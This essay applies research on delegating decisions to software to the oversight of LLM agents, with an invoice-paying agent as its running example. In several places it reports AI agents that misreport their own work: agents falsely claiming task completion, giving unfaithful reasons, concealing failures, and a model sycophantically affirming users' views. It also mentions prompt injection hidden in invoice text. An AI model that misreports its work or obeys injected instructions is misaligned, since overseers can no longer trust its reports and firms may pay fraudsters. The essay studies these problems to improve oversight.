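# What information systems research on delegating decisions to software teaches about overseeing AI agents

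## What does it mean to delegate a decision to software?

Delegation means giving another party the right to carry out a task, along with some responsibility for the result. People have delegated to software for decades. Banks let scoring programs turn down loan applications, pilots fly with the autopilot on, and warehouses let programs reorder stock. Researchers study this kind of delegation in information systems (IS), the academic field that covers how people and organisations use software at work, as well as in management and in human factors, the study of how people operate machines. Between them, they have measured when people refuse the software's help, how often they override it (replace its decision with their own) and how well they check it.

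Most information systems (IS) research on delegating decisions to software predates LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, for example by editing files, sending messages or moving money. Companies that deploy agents generally expect a person, the overseer, to notice, stop or correct what goes wrong. IS research should be useful to overseers, but how useful depends on how closely agents resemble the software the researchers studied.

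### Advice, handover and supervision

Studies of people and decision software cover three different arrangements, often under the same labels.

In the simplest arrangement, the software gives advice and a person decides. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared how much people relied on advice from an algorithm and from other people. Nothing happened until participants settled on an answer, and they could ignore the algorithm if they distrusted it.

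A handover goes further because the person chooses beforehand who will decide and then has to accept the result. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) reports three experiments of this type, in which 841 people weighed whether to have an algorithm or a human make financial and romantic decisions for them. Participants had to trade control over the decision against the prospect of a better outcome.

Under supervision, the software acts while a person watches and can step in. A pilot using autopilot is in this position, as is anyone responsible for an LLM agent. The supervisor makes few decisions. The most important is whether to intervene, and there is no set time for making it.

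Mixing the arrangements has made the evidence hard to interpret. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl reviewed 84 experiments from 29 publications in *Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?* (2020) and found the results inconclusive. Some experiments showed algorithm aversion (relying on software less than on a human, or on oneself, when the software is at least as good) and others algorithm appreciation (giving advice more weight because it comes from software). The algorithm's agency was among the factors that influenced which response people showed. In *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making* (2024), the same three researchers wrote that the field still had no shared understanding of what the two terms mean or how to measure them. They sorted the studies by whether people were evaluating the algorithm, a human advisor, their own judgment or some combination.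 The distinction matters even within a single paper. Logg and colleagues found that appreciation was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own than when the alternative was another person's estimate.

The finding that people distrust algorithms concerns how they treat advice, so it doesn't by itself show that overseers will be too suspicious of an agent they supervise. That conclusion may be right, but it needs a separate argument.

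LLMs also make it harder to distinguish taking advice from delegating. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) describes an investor who asks a language model to read a company's filing and recommend an action. This is nominally advice, but the investor has handed over both the gathering of information and the analysis, and gets back a judgment instead of a document. Once the model can change things in outside systems, it no longer even appears to be only advising. According to *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), using such an agent "is itself an act of delegation".

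### Baird and Maruping's framework

Information systems (IS) researchers long explained software at work through the idea of "use", in which a person has a goal and applies a program to it. In *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use* (2021), Baird and Maruping objected that this view treats the program as a passive tool that cannot initiate an action or take on responsibility for a good outcome when the outcome is uncertain. They argued that a newer generation of software does both, accepts tasks with ambiguous requirements, and is not always subordinate to the person. They called such software "agentic IS artifacts" (in this field, an artifact is any system that people have built) and proposed that researchers study delegation to and from it as well as use.

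They define delegation as "the transfer of rights and responsibilities for task execution and outcomes ...", a definition that *Task delegation from AI to humans* (Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues, 2023) adopts. The object of study is then a pair, one human and one piece of software, rather than a user with attitudes towards a tool. Each member of the pair has attributes that affect how the delegation goes.

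Baird and Maruping group these attributes into endowments, preferences and roles. Endowments are what a party has and can do. Svensson and Keller applied the framework to ChatGPT in *Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). They count knowledge, memory and attention to detail among a programmer's endowments, and training data and processing power among the software's. A person's preferences include a rough weighing of effort against time saved, while ChatGPT's come from its developers, who trained it on human feedback. The delegator's role is to transfer rights and responsibilities, and the proxy's is to accept them. Either the person or the software can take either role. Guggenberger and colleagues describe a breast-screening program from the company Vara that settles the mammograms it can classify with high confidence and refers the doubtful ones to a radiologist,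 which makes the software the delegator in those cases.

Three mechanisms connect the two parties. Appraisal is one party's assessment of the other's endowments compared with its own. It may be reasoned or emotional, and it changes with experience. Distribution is the transfer, which can be a simple handover or negotiated, and can include rules on how the proxy does the work. Coordination is monitoring progress, changing the rules and answering questions after the transfer. It takes the delegator's time and attention, and it goes better when the parties are accountable and predictable and share an understanding of the task. The outcome then affects the next appraisal.

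Most of what people usually call oversight is coordination. But if an organisation misjudges the software or gives it too much freedom, the coordinator will have more to do than a person can manage. A failure of oversight may well have begun at an earlier stage.

Baird and Maruping offer the framework as a vocabulary for building models that others can test, not as a finding, and it doesn't cover how well people appraise or monitor software. Svensson and Keller applied it to interviews with 17 second-year students in Sweden who had used ChatGPT for programming coursework. The students appraised the software, which never appraised them. They usually handed over tasks without negotiating and did nearly all the coordinating, though ChatGPT asked for clarification a few times. This is a believable picture of working with a chatbot. However, Svensson and Keller sorted the transcripts only into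 the framework's own categories, so the interviews could illustrate the framework but could hardly have shown it to be wrong.

The word "responsibilities" is the weakest part of the definition. Software can take on responsibility for a task in the sense that nobody else is doing it, but Svensson and Keller note that a human usually has to answer for it when the task goes wrong. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, hold that delegation differs from splitting a job into parts because it assigns authority and responsibility, and therefore involves accountability for outcomes. With present software, the agent carries out the task, but a person who may not have seen what it did is still held accountable. Principal-agent theory in economics covers a related problem, in which one party hires another whose interests and information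 differ from its own.

### Agents, tool calls and permission prompts

A chatbot answers and then waits for the user, while an agent "directs its own processes and tool use when accomplishing a task", as the AI developer Anthropic defines it in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs a person's input.

Anthropic breaks an agent down into four components. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails the model works under, such as a rule to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. The tools are the services the model can operate, like email or accounting software; without them it can read a receipt but not file it. The environment is where the agent runs, which determines the files and systems it can reach. Unlike a forecasting program, the same model can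 be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so a good record in the first is weak evidence about the second.

A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a command, changing a record or sending an email. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls sampled from its customers' traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half were for software engineering. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. These figures are Claude's estimates from looking at one call at a time, and some of the actions may have been simulated. The same research measured how long Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. The median was around 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted over 45 minutes, nearly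 twice as long as three months earlier.

A permission prompt is a request that the overseer approve one tool call before it runs. Users of Anthropic's apps can set each kind of action to always run, need approval or be off limits. For example, an agent may be free to read a calendar but need approval to send an invitation. The actions a person has allowed make up the agent's scope of authority. In Baird and Maruping's terms, the settings are part of distribution, and each prompt is a small part of coordination.

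An approval prompt resembles advice in that the software proposes and the person decides. It differs in that it concerns a single step in a plan the person did not draw up, it interrupts other work, and dozens or hundreds of others may arrive the same day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

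Other designs are already replacing the approval prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of prompts, and announces an automated check that replaces them by default on individual and team plans from August 2026. A classifier allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. After a block, Claude looks for another route or asks the user. Manual prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Someone overseeing such an agent therefore supervises both the agent and the classifier that checks it.

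Agents also start some of the coordination themselves by escalating, which means stopping to hand a decision to a person. ChatGPT rarely did anything like this for the Swedish students. In Anthropic's measurements, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic adds that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

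### The invoice agent

Imagine a manufacturer that delegates paying its suppliers to an LLM agent. The agent monitors the mailbox where suppliers send invoices. It finds the purchase order for each invoice, compares the goods and prices, and issues the payment if they match. When a supplier writes that it has changed banks, the agent updates the account details on file. An accounts clerk oversees all this alongside other duties.

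Products on sale come close to this. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes an agent that collects invoices from a mailbox, extracts their contents and identifies the supplier. A human "agent supervisor" reviews the incoming email and its attachment and can help identify the supplier. The preview requires some steps that Microsoft intends to make optional later. One of the agents in SAP's *Autonomous Finance* takes payment requests from documents and emails and initiates the payments.

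This example illustrates Baird and Maruping's mechanisms. The manufacturer might appraise the agent by running it on last year's invoices. It might then let the agent pay any invoice under €5,000 that matches an order, and require the clerk's approval above that. The clerk coordinates with the agent by answering its prompts and reading its daily summary.

The agent's tool calls carry very different risks. Looking up an order changes nothing. Editing a supplier's bank details looks clerical and moves no money, but every later payment to that supplier depends on it. Suppose a fraudster sent the message about the new bank. The agent correctly matches the next invoice to a genuine order, then sends the right amount to the wrong account. *Reading Is Not Using* describes this type of failure in general terms, where software completes an intermediate step that anyone could verify but still misses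 the objective. A clerk who spot-checked the matching would find no errors. The fraudster could also hide instructions to the agent in the invoice text, an attack known as prompt injection. Anthropic says its several layers of defence against this attack offer no guarantee.

### Five comparisons between studied software and an agent

A finding about earlier software should hold for the invoice agent if whatever produced the finding is still present. Five comparisons do much to settle whether it is, while surface resemblance and the novelty of the technology do not settle it. The comparisons draw on the task characteristics set out by Tomašev and colleagues, and on the account in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) of why an agent is harder to oversee than a program with a single output.

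1. Does the software advise or act? A person who receives advice has to make a decision, and may have formed a view before the advice came. The clerk may never form a view about a given invoice at all. Findings that rest on people comparing the software's answer with their own need some substitute for that comparison before they can apply to an agent that simply pays.

2. Are its decisions repeated and alike, or is the work one long open-ended task? Someone who watches a program make a hundred similar forecasts can learn roughly how often it is right. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list in advance all the sequences of actions an agent might take, because its developers built it to work without step-by-step instructions. The invoice agent falls in between. Matching is repetitive, and a clerk could keep a tally of errors. Sorting out a disputed delivery over two weeks of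 emails is a task of its own, and success at the one says little about the other. An agent that writes software or does research is further still from the forecasting program, so the invoice agent is a fairly friendly case for the older findings.

3. Does feedback arrive? Baird and Maruping's loop from outcome to appraisal works only if somebody learns the outcome. An experimenter can show participants the correct answer after every round. A supplier whom the agent has underpaid will complain within weeks, whereas one it has paid twice may keep quiet until an auditor finds the payment. Feedback of that sort is slow and also lopsided, and a clerk who relied on it would come to think the agent errs in only one direction. Tomašev and colleagues make a related point about verifiability: where checking a result is difficult or expensive, the delegator needs either a highly trusted proxy or costly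 human oversight.

4. Can errors be undone? Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email or flagging a database entry with sending the email, deleting the database or executing a trade. Anthropic's figure of 0.8% irreversible actions sounds reassuring, but it is a share of calls and agents make a great many. At that rate an agent that makes a thousand calls a day takes eight irreversible actions a day. The average also comes from traffic heavy in software engineering, and an agent whose purpose is to send money would presumably stand well above it. Where errors are permanent, an overseer who notices them afterwards has noticed too late, however sharp the eye.

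5. Must the overseer rely on the software's own account of what it did? A sales forecast contains no story about itself, and in due course the sales figures confirm it or they don't. An agent reports on its own work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, misrepresented the output of their tools, or wrote reports that concealed failures. The invoice agent's clerk has some protection, since the bank statement exists whatever the daily summary says. But the clerk has to open it, and a bank statement will not reveal why the agent accepted a new account number.

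Whether a finding applies to an AI agent depends on whether the agent shares the feature that caused the finding, not on how many features it shares with the software studied. If people abandoned a forecasting program because they saw it fail, they may not react the same way to an agent whose failures they never see. If people missed errors because their attention faded while they monitored a dull, reliable process, it makes little difference whether that process was producing forecasts or making payments.

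Each finding gets one of four verdicts. It *carries over* when its cause is still present with an agent. It *carries over under a stated condition* when the cause is present in only some deployments. For example, a result that depends on quick feedback might hold at a firm that reconciles its supplier accounts daily but not at one that reconciles them yearly. A finding *does not carry over* when the cause is no longer present. It is *untested* when nobody has yet studied agents closely enough to tell, even if the analogy seems natural.

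## Do people prefer human judgment or software?

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that statistical formulas predict better than human experts. The experts were sceptical, and over the years anecdotes of such scepticism, like Meehl's, led to a general belief that people distrust software's judgment. According to Logg and colleagues, no one tested that belief for decades, and the tests then gave conflicting results. Their own experiments mostly contradict the belief.

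### How much weight people give to advice

Logg and colleagues used a design that researchers call the judge-advisor system. A participant makes an estimate, sees a piece of advice and then makes a final estimate. Weight on advice (WOA) measures how far the participant moved towards the advice:

WOA = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a clerk guesses that a delivery should cost €1,000, and an adviser estimates €1,400. If the clerk then settles on €1,100, she has moved €100 of the €400 between the two estimates, so her weight of advice (WOA) is 0.25. It would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it. People should generally give advice from one randomly chosen person a weight of about 0.5, because averaging two people's guesses cancels some of their errors. In earlier research, people moved only 30–35% of the way toward the advice.

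In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All of them saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off his actual weight. Some were told that this was the average estimate of earlier participants. Others were told that an algorithm had calculated it from those participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm only averaged the estimates. The average weight on advice (WOA) was 0.45 among people told the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those told it came from other people.

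The pattern held for less obviously mathematical tasks. People forecasting the chart positions of songs gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.37 and other people's advice 0.21. When people guessed how attractive one stranger would find another, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues showed the materials for the dating experiment to 119 academics, recruited largely through a mailing list for researchers on judgment and decision making. The academics predicted that participants would give more weight to other people's advice than to the algorithm's.

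Because the advice was identical in both conditions, only the label can explain the difference. Participants had little else to go on and knew nothing about the algorithm's record, so they were reacting to whatever the word "algorithm" brought to mind. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define it, the most common answer, given by 42%, was some kind of equation or calculation. It makes sense to trust a calculation when the answer is a number. People may not think of an LLM agent that answers suppliers' emails in the same way.

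People can also give software more weight than a person and still give it far too little. In another experiment, with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people. Participants gave the single person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, when the right weights were about 0.5 and close to 1.

### When the alternative is one's own judgment

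In another experiment, Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to choose whether an algorithm's estimate or a person's should determine their bonus. The task was to rank a US state by its number of departing airline passengers. Participants chose before seeing any data on the state or making an estimate, so they were delegating a small decision rather than taking advice. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's. When the alternative was their own, 66% did.

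The drop occurred because people thought more highly of their own estimate than of a stranger's; confidence in the algorithm was practically the same in both groups. Two thirds were still willing to let software they had never seen at work decide their pay.

Professionals were harder to persuade. Logg and colleagues asked 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 online participants to do the photograph task and make three forecasts, about Tesla's deliveries, sanctions over a cyber attack and the timing of Brexit. The online participants again gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals heavily discounted both, and with algorithmic advice they were less accurate than the online participants.

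That last result rests on only three forecasts. In one of them, the advice gave a 12% chance of sanctions that governments later imposed, so ignoring it did not hurt a professional's accuracy. The two groups also differed in more than expertise. The evidence that professionals resist advice is fairly solid, but the claim that this makes them less accurate needs to be tested on more questions.

### Two meta-analyses

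A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. Researchers often put those results on one scale using Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). In the photograph experiment, the averages were 0.15 apart and the standard deviation was about 0.36, so *d* was 0.42. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In both meta-analyses below, a negative *d* means that people preferred humans.

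Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation*, pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people favour AI only when they believe that it is better than a human at the task and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment. The data fitted this proposal, with a *d* of 0.27 in favour of AI when both conditions held and −0.50, in favour of humans, in all other cases. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.50 means that a randomly chosen rating of the human will be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 64% of the time.

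MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or dating a painting. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer, where AI does at least as well as people, because they want someone to consider their particular case. They also resist it for recommending films. People can also disagree about the same use of software, since a recruiter may see ranking CVs as impersonal work while the applicants find it very personal.

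This idea has two weaknesses. First, participants in the original studies did not rate the AI's capability. A separate group of coders rated each task afterwards, so "perceived capability" is the coders' perception. Second, the two questions leave a lot unexplained. In the supplement, Qin and colleagues re-sorted the studies by splitting the ratings at the median. The favourable group then had an average *d* of 0.20, but an 80% prediction interval, the range in which most comparable new studies should fall, ran from −0.26 to 0.66. People would therefore still be averse to using AI for some tasks that meet both conditions. But the idea did better than its rivals. When Qin and colleagues sorted tasks by how analytical or emotional they were, the groupings did not predict appreciation.

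Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found mild aversion to AI overall (*d* = −0.21). *Descriptive Statistics*, the output they published with the paper, gives a 95% prediction interval of −1.20 to 0.78, so the next study could reasonably find strong aversion or strong appreciation. The average is therefore much less useful than the breakdown by type of study.

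| Studies in which | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| the software had extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
| the software had limited autonomy | −0.05 |
| the alternative was a human expert | −0.27 |
| the alternative was a human non-expert | 0.01 |
| the software performed worse than the human | −0.53 |
| the two performed equally well | −0.23 |
| the software performed better | −0.11 |
| the period was 2015–2019 | −0.42 |
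| the period was 2020 onwards | −0.12 |

For LLM agents, the first two rows matter most. Aversion was clear where the software had extensive autonomy and statistically indistinguishable from zero where it had little. An agent that pays suppliers has extensive autonomy, so the small overall average probably understates how reluctant people would be to give it that job. The last two rows show that aversion has shrunk a great deal, which suggests less reluctance. The most recent studies in the set date from 2023, and Qin and colleagues' set ends in 2022, so few participants in either can have had much experience with a capable language model, let alone an agent.

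The two papers contradict each other about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots, though based on only 13 effect sizes. This hardly matters for software agents, but it shows how much the results for a category can depend on which studies happen to fall into it.

### Why the results conflict

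Much of the disagreement is about what counts as preferring a human. Jussupow and colleagues propose defining algorithm aversion as a preference for humans over algorithms in decision-making. They also classify studies by whose judgment people were evaluating, which helps explain the disagreement.

Logg and colleagues' 88% and 66%, for example, come from comparisons that differ only in which human the software was compared with. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, average aversion disappears when the human is a non-expert rather than an expert. Two studies of "attitudes to algorithms" can therefore reach different conclusions and both be right if one compares software with a doctor and the other compares it with a passer-by.

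Logg and colleagues point out another difficulty with comparing software to experts. Nobody knows exactly how much weight one doctor's opinion deserves, so it is hard to say whether a patient who follows the doctor over the computer is making a mistake. The patient may reasonably believe that the doctor is better. Aversion here means refusing software that is at least as good as the doctor, so showing it requires evidence of how good each one is.

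Jussupow and colleagues also distinguish an algorithm as a computational procedure from one embedded in an object, whether physical or not. Logg and colleagues' participants judged a procedure, but someone deciding about an LLM agent judges a product with a name, a writing style and a company behind it. Their opinion of any of these may affect the decision.

The finance director may be comparing the invoice agent with an outside bookkeeping firm, while the clerk compares it with herself. The evidence suggests that the clerk will be less keen to use it, even if both think equally well of it.

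### What people say and what they do

The attitudes people report, such as how much they trust a program, can differ from their behaviour, such as which adviser they pick, how much they revise an estimate or where they put their money. Logg and colleagues note that people may endorse an adviser and then fail to act on the advice because they are attached to their first intuition.

The meta-analyses disagree on whether people favour software more in their attitudes or in their behaviour. Qin and colleagues found appreciation more pronounced in attitudes. Zehnle and colleagues found aversion slightly weaker where studies measured behaviour (−0.14, against −0.23 elsewhere), but the difference could easily be chance. According to their abstract, effects shrink as studies come closer to real conditions, yet in their published output, neither behavioural measures nor real incentives nor a field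 setting makes a significant difference on its own. The evidence is also limited, since only 67 of the 440 effect sizes came from measures of behaviour and 21 from the field.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it by text with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The study's 572 participants included the human advisers. People rated the model far more trustworthy than the human adviser (*d* = 0.92) and its advice more convincing. But donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were not statistically significant, which makes the preference for the model hard to interpret.

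The experiment can't show that people admire a language model's advice and then ignore it. When advisers named a sum, the model suggested £36.70 on average and the humans suggested £35.90, so donations after each kind of advice could have matched even if everyone had followed it.

The model arrived at that sum by accommodating the other person. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly, without a conversation, it gave the full £97 to the charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it affirmed what people meant to do in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. Weight on advice assumes that the advice stays fixed and only the person's estimate can change. With a language model, the advice may change first, so a person who hardly changes her estimate may look independent when the model has merely adopted her view.

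Other recent work also finds that people view language models' writing favorably. In the two studies in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), with 210 participants, experts compared advice from language models with the most upvoted advice on Reddit and ranked the models' advice higher both overall and for warmth. But these rankings measure the quality of the advice, not people's willingness to hand over the decision.

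Language models can also be the ones deciding whether to rely on a person or software. In one study in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models had to bet on either an algorithm or a human expert with the same overall performance. All but two of the models consistently favoured the algorithm, although the paper's first study found the opposite bias. A firm that lets one agent assign work to others therefore can't assume that the agent will be as reluctant to rely on software as a human manager might be.

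### Refusing software on principle

*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) describes algorithm aversion as occurring even though algorithms generally outperform people. The paper also describes softer forms, in which people have no clear evidence of who performs better. This description makes aversion look like something to overcome.

Hannon, Ciriello and Gal (2024), in *Just Because We Can, Doesn't Mean We Should*, object that most research treats refusal as bias or irrationality because it assumes that people judge software by its usefulness, or should. They argue that people may be judging by their values instead. Drawing on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, they describe some aversion as principled resistance, which may help to bring software into line with what a society needs. A manager might accept that a program predicts poor performance better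 than she does and still believe, perhaps rightly, that no program should decide whom to dismiss, however accurate it is.

The argument is conceptual, so it leaves open how much refusal is principled. In *Aversion vs. Abstinence*, Hannon, Gal and Dar-Nimrod collected open-ended responses to the possible use of decision software in a value-laden setting and looked for distinct kinds of reluctance and receptiveness. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, used an experiment to separate aversion that comes from beliefs about ability from aversion that comes from disliking the choice of an algorithm as such. Better performance should remove the first kind but not the second. Participants judged answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them, and showed no aversion in that task.

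Zehnle and colleagues found much stronger aversion to software in legal and public safety settings (−0.45) and in social welfare (−0.40) than in operations and management (−0.12). This is consistent with people having moral objections to software that makes decisions about offenders and benefit claimants, but they may also simply think it would do the job badly.

The objection is weaker against experiments like those of Logg and colleagues, where there is a correct answer and a reward for getting close to it. People who discount good advice when estimating a man's weight aren't acting on a value that anyone would defend. Decisions about what an agent may do at work can involve such values. If employees refuse to let an agent reject a supplier's complaint, a company that treats the refusal as a training problem may be overriding a sound judgment about who should answer for the decision.

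### From accepting software to overseeing it

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 effect sizes covering more than 119,000 people and again found a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI. They define behavioural acceptance as deciding to use AI and first using it, before it becomes part of daily routine. Most research on preferences stops at about that point, which is where an overseer's work begins. By the time the clerk watches the invoice agent, she or her employer has already delegated the payments.

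The research is still useful for predicting who will delegate and what they will delegate. A manager deciding whether to adopt an agent can hold the beliefs that Qin and colleagues identified, about ability and the need for personal treatment, as easily as someone deciding whether to use a forecasting program. But the finding applies to agents only when the person is free to choose, so we can infer little from it about a clerk whose employer has installed the agent and told her to supervise it.

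It also points to a risk, because people's willingness to delegate a task is a poor guide to whether delegating it is safe. Matching invoices is impersonal work that most people would expect software to do well, so they should willingly delegate it. The same is true of updating a supplier's bank details, which is far more dangerous. Neither of Qin and colleagues' two questions covers what happens if the software gets it wrong. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, aversion was somewhat stronger for tasks with serious consequences (−0.28, against −0.17), but the difference was not significant.

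Weight on advice does not apply to an agent that acts on its own, because the formula needs a first estimate and the clerk may not have made one. Even when the agent asks for permission, she sees its proposal before she has formed a view. A firm could have her write down what she expects to pay on a sample of invoices before she sees the agent's figures. It could then measure how far she defers to the agent and whether she is right to.

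Researchers have not tested whether reluctance to delegate makes someone a better overseer. A clerk who dislikes the agent might check its payments more closely, or she might insist on handling the difficult suppliers herself and approve everything else without checking. Neither large meta-analysis compares how well willing and reluctant people check software after handing over a task. The answer may matter most in firms that ask for volunteers to supervise an agent, since volunteers will presumably be people who already think well of it.

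## How do people react when software makes a mistake?

In the experiments that found algorithm appreciation, people mostly judged software they had never seen perform. They might have stopped trusting it once they saw it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested this by letting some people see a model's results before deciding whether to rely on it.

### Watching a model get it wrong

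In their first study, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer. They used real data on past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast how each student had ranked among classmates. A statistical model also forecast these rankings from the same data.

Dietvorst and colleagues randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answer after each. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true answers. A third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts for ten more students or on the model's.

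The model was the better bet for every group. People's forecasts contained 15–29% more error than the model's in the admissions task, and 90–97% more in a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers. Most people who had not seen the model perform bet on it. People who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it in all four studies that varied what people saw, and most of them bet on the human. People who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83% of them had watched it beat the human.

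The size of the effect varied a great deal. The published test statistics imply a correlation between seeing both sets of forecasts and rejecting the model of about 0.38 in the first admissions study, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline studies. People may have been more forgiving in the airline studies because the model's advantage was much larger. But those studies also recruited participants online rather than in a university laboratory, so the comparison is only suggestive.

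The control group had more confidence in the model than in themselves (3.04 against 2.70 on a five-point scale), so a general dislike of software can't explain the aversion. Confidence in the model was 2.49 among people who had seen only its results. Seeing the model err reduced confidence in it in all four studies, but seeing the human err reduced confidence in the human in only one, even though the human's errors were larger. People also reacted this way when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in their own judgment can't fully explain it. Some people refused a model they had never seen fail, so seeing errors is not the only cause of aversion.

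### When losing trust is reasonable

A failure is evidence, and trust should fall after one. How far it should fall depends on what the trust rests on.

Suppose the clerk who oversees the invoice agent believes that it handles 99% of invoices correctly. Call that estimate *p*, and let *n* be the number of checked invoices that her belief is worth. After one more invoice, which the agent gets wrong, her estimate should be:

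new estimate = (*n* × *p*) ÷ (*n* + 1)

If she has checked 1,000 invoices, the estimate falls from 99% to 98.9%. If the agent is new and the 99% comes from a sales brochure, she might give that figure only as much weight as ten checked invoices, and the estimate falls to 90%. She should now expect 11 errors per thousand invoices from the first agent and 100 from the second, up from 10 for each.

If the clerk would get 3% of the invoices wrong herself, she should keep the first agent and stop relying on the second until it has built up a record. Only dropping the first agent would be algorithm aversion, because she would be replacing it with something worse.

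The calculation assumes that invoices are much alike. The agent's first failure to spot a fraudulent change of bank details should count almost as heavily as the same failure by a new agent, no matter how many invoices it has matched correctly.

By this standard, some of the loss of confidence in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments was justified. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only about six. People who had seen the model's forecasts expected 15, which was still far too high. Their choices are harder to defend, since they expected to get only about nine exactly right themselves. Even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen its forecasts chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

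More recent experiments don't show that people generally overreact to errors. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction after its successes and failures, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence.

How people react to a mistake can also depend on whether the software is overconfident or underconfident. *Learning to Trust* (2026) fitted a learning model to people's reactions to AI systems that reported their confidence. When a system was overconfident, people revised their basic trust more after errors than after correct answers (learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29). When it was underconfident, they revised it more after correct answers (0.51, against 0.14 for errors). This is sensible, because a confident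 mistake reveals more about an overconfident system than another correct answer does.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gives weak support to the older finding of aversion. After an AI recommendation that looked plainly wrong to them, people moved their probability estimates by 0.049 on the next task, compared with 0.079 at other times. Most of that gap disappeared after adjustments for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations.

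The type of decision may explain part of the disagreement. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to make a single all-or-nothing choice between a model and a human, so a modest loss of confidence can lead someone to reject the model entirely. People who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in it and the human, and most people with equal confidence chose the human. A clerk deciding whether to switch off an agent faces the same kind of choice, while one deciding how many of the agent's payments to check can adjust the number gradually.

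### Errors that nobody sees

Participants in the 2015 experiments learned the actual outcome after every practice forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms when they don't see the errors.

Errors by LLM agents often go unnoticed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that report finishing a task when they haven't. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps where the database shows what the agent did, such false reports made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signalled completion. The agent may not know about the failure either. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated a tool's failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in about 59% when it failed quietly. An agent that misses the fault can carry a wrong value into its later steps, and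 its overseer gets no signal to react to.

If the clerk learns of one error in ten, an agent that mishandles 3% of invoices will seem to mishandle 0.3%. She could reason perfectly from what she sees and still trust the agent far too much. The errors she sees may also be the less serious ones, since users in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) rated the more severe kinds of failure as harder to notice. She might lose patience with an agent that writes clumsy emails and keep one that pays the wrong account. She could also end up trusting an agent that conceals its mistakes more than one that admits them.

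People's reaction to software errors therefore carries over to LLM agents only if the overseer learns about individual errors and is free to give the work to someone else. Overseers who don't learn about individual errors are more likely to trust the agent too much than too little. The experiments don't show what an overseer would do if she lost trust in the agent but couldn't reassign the work.

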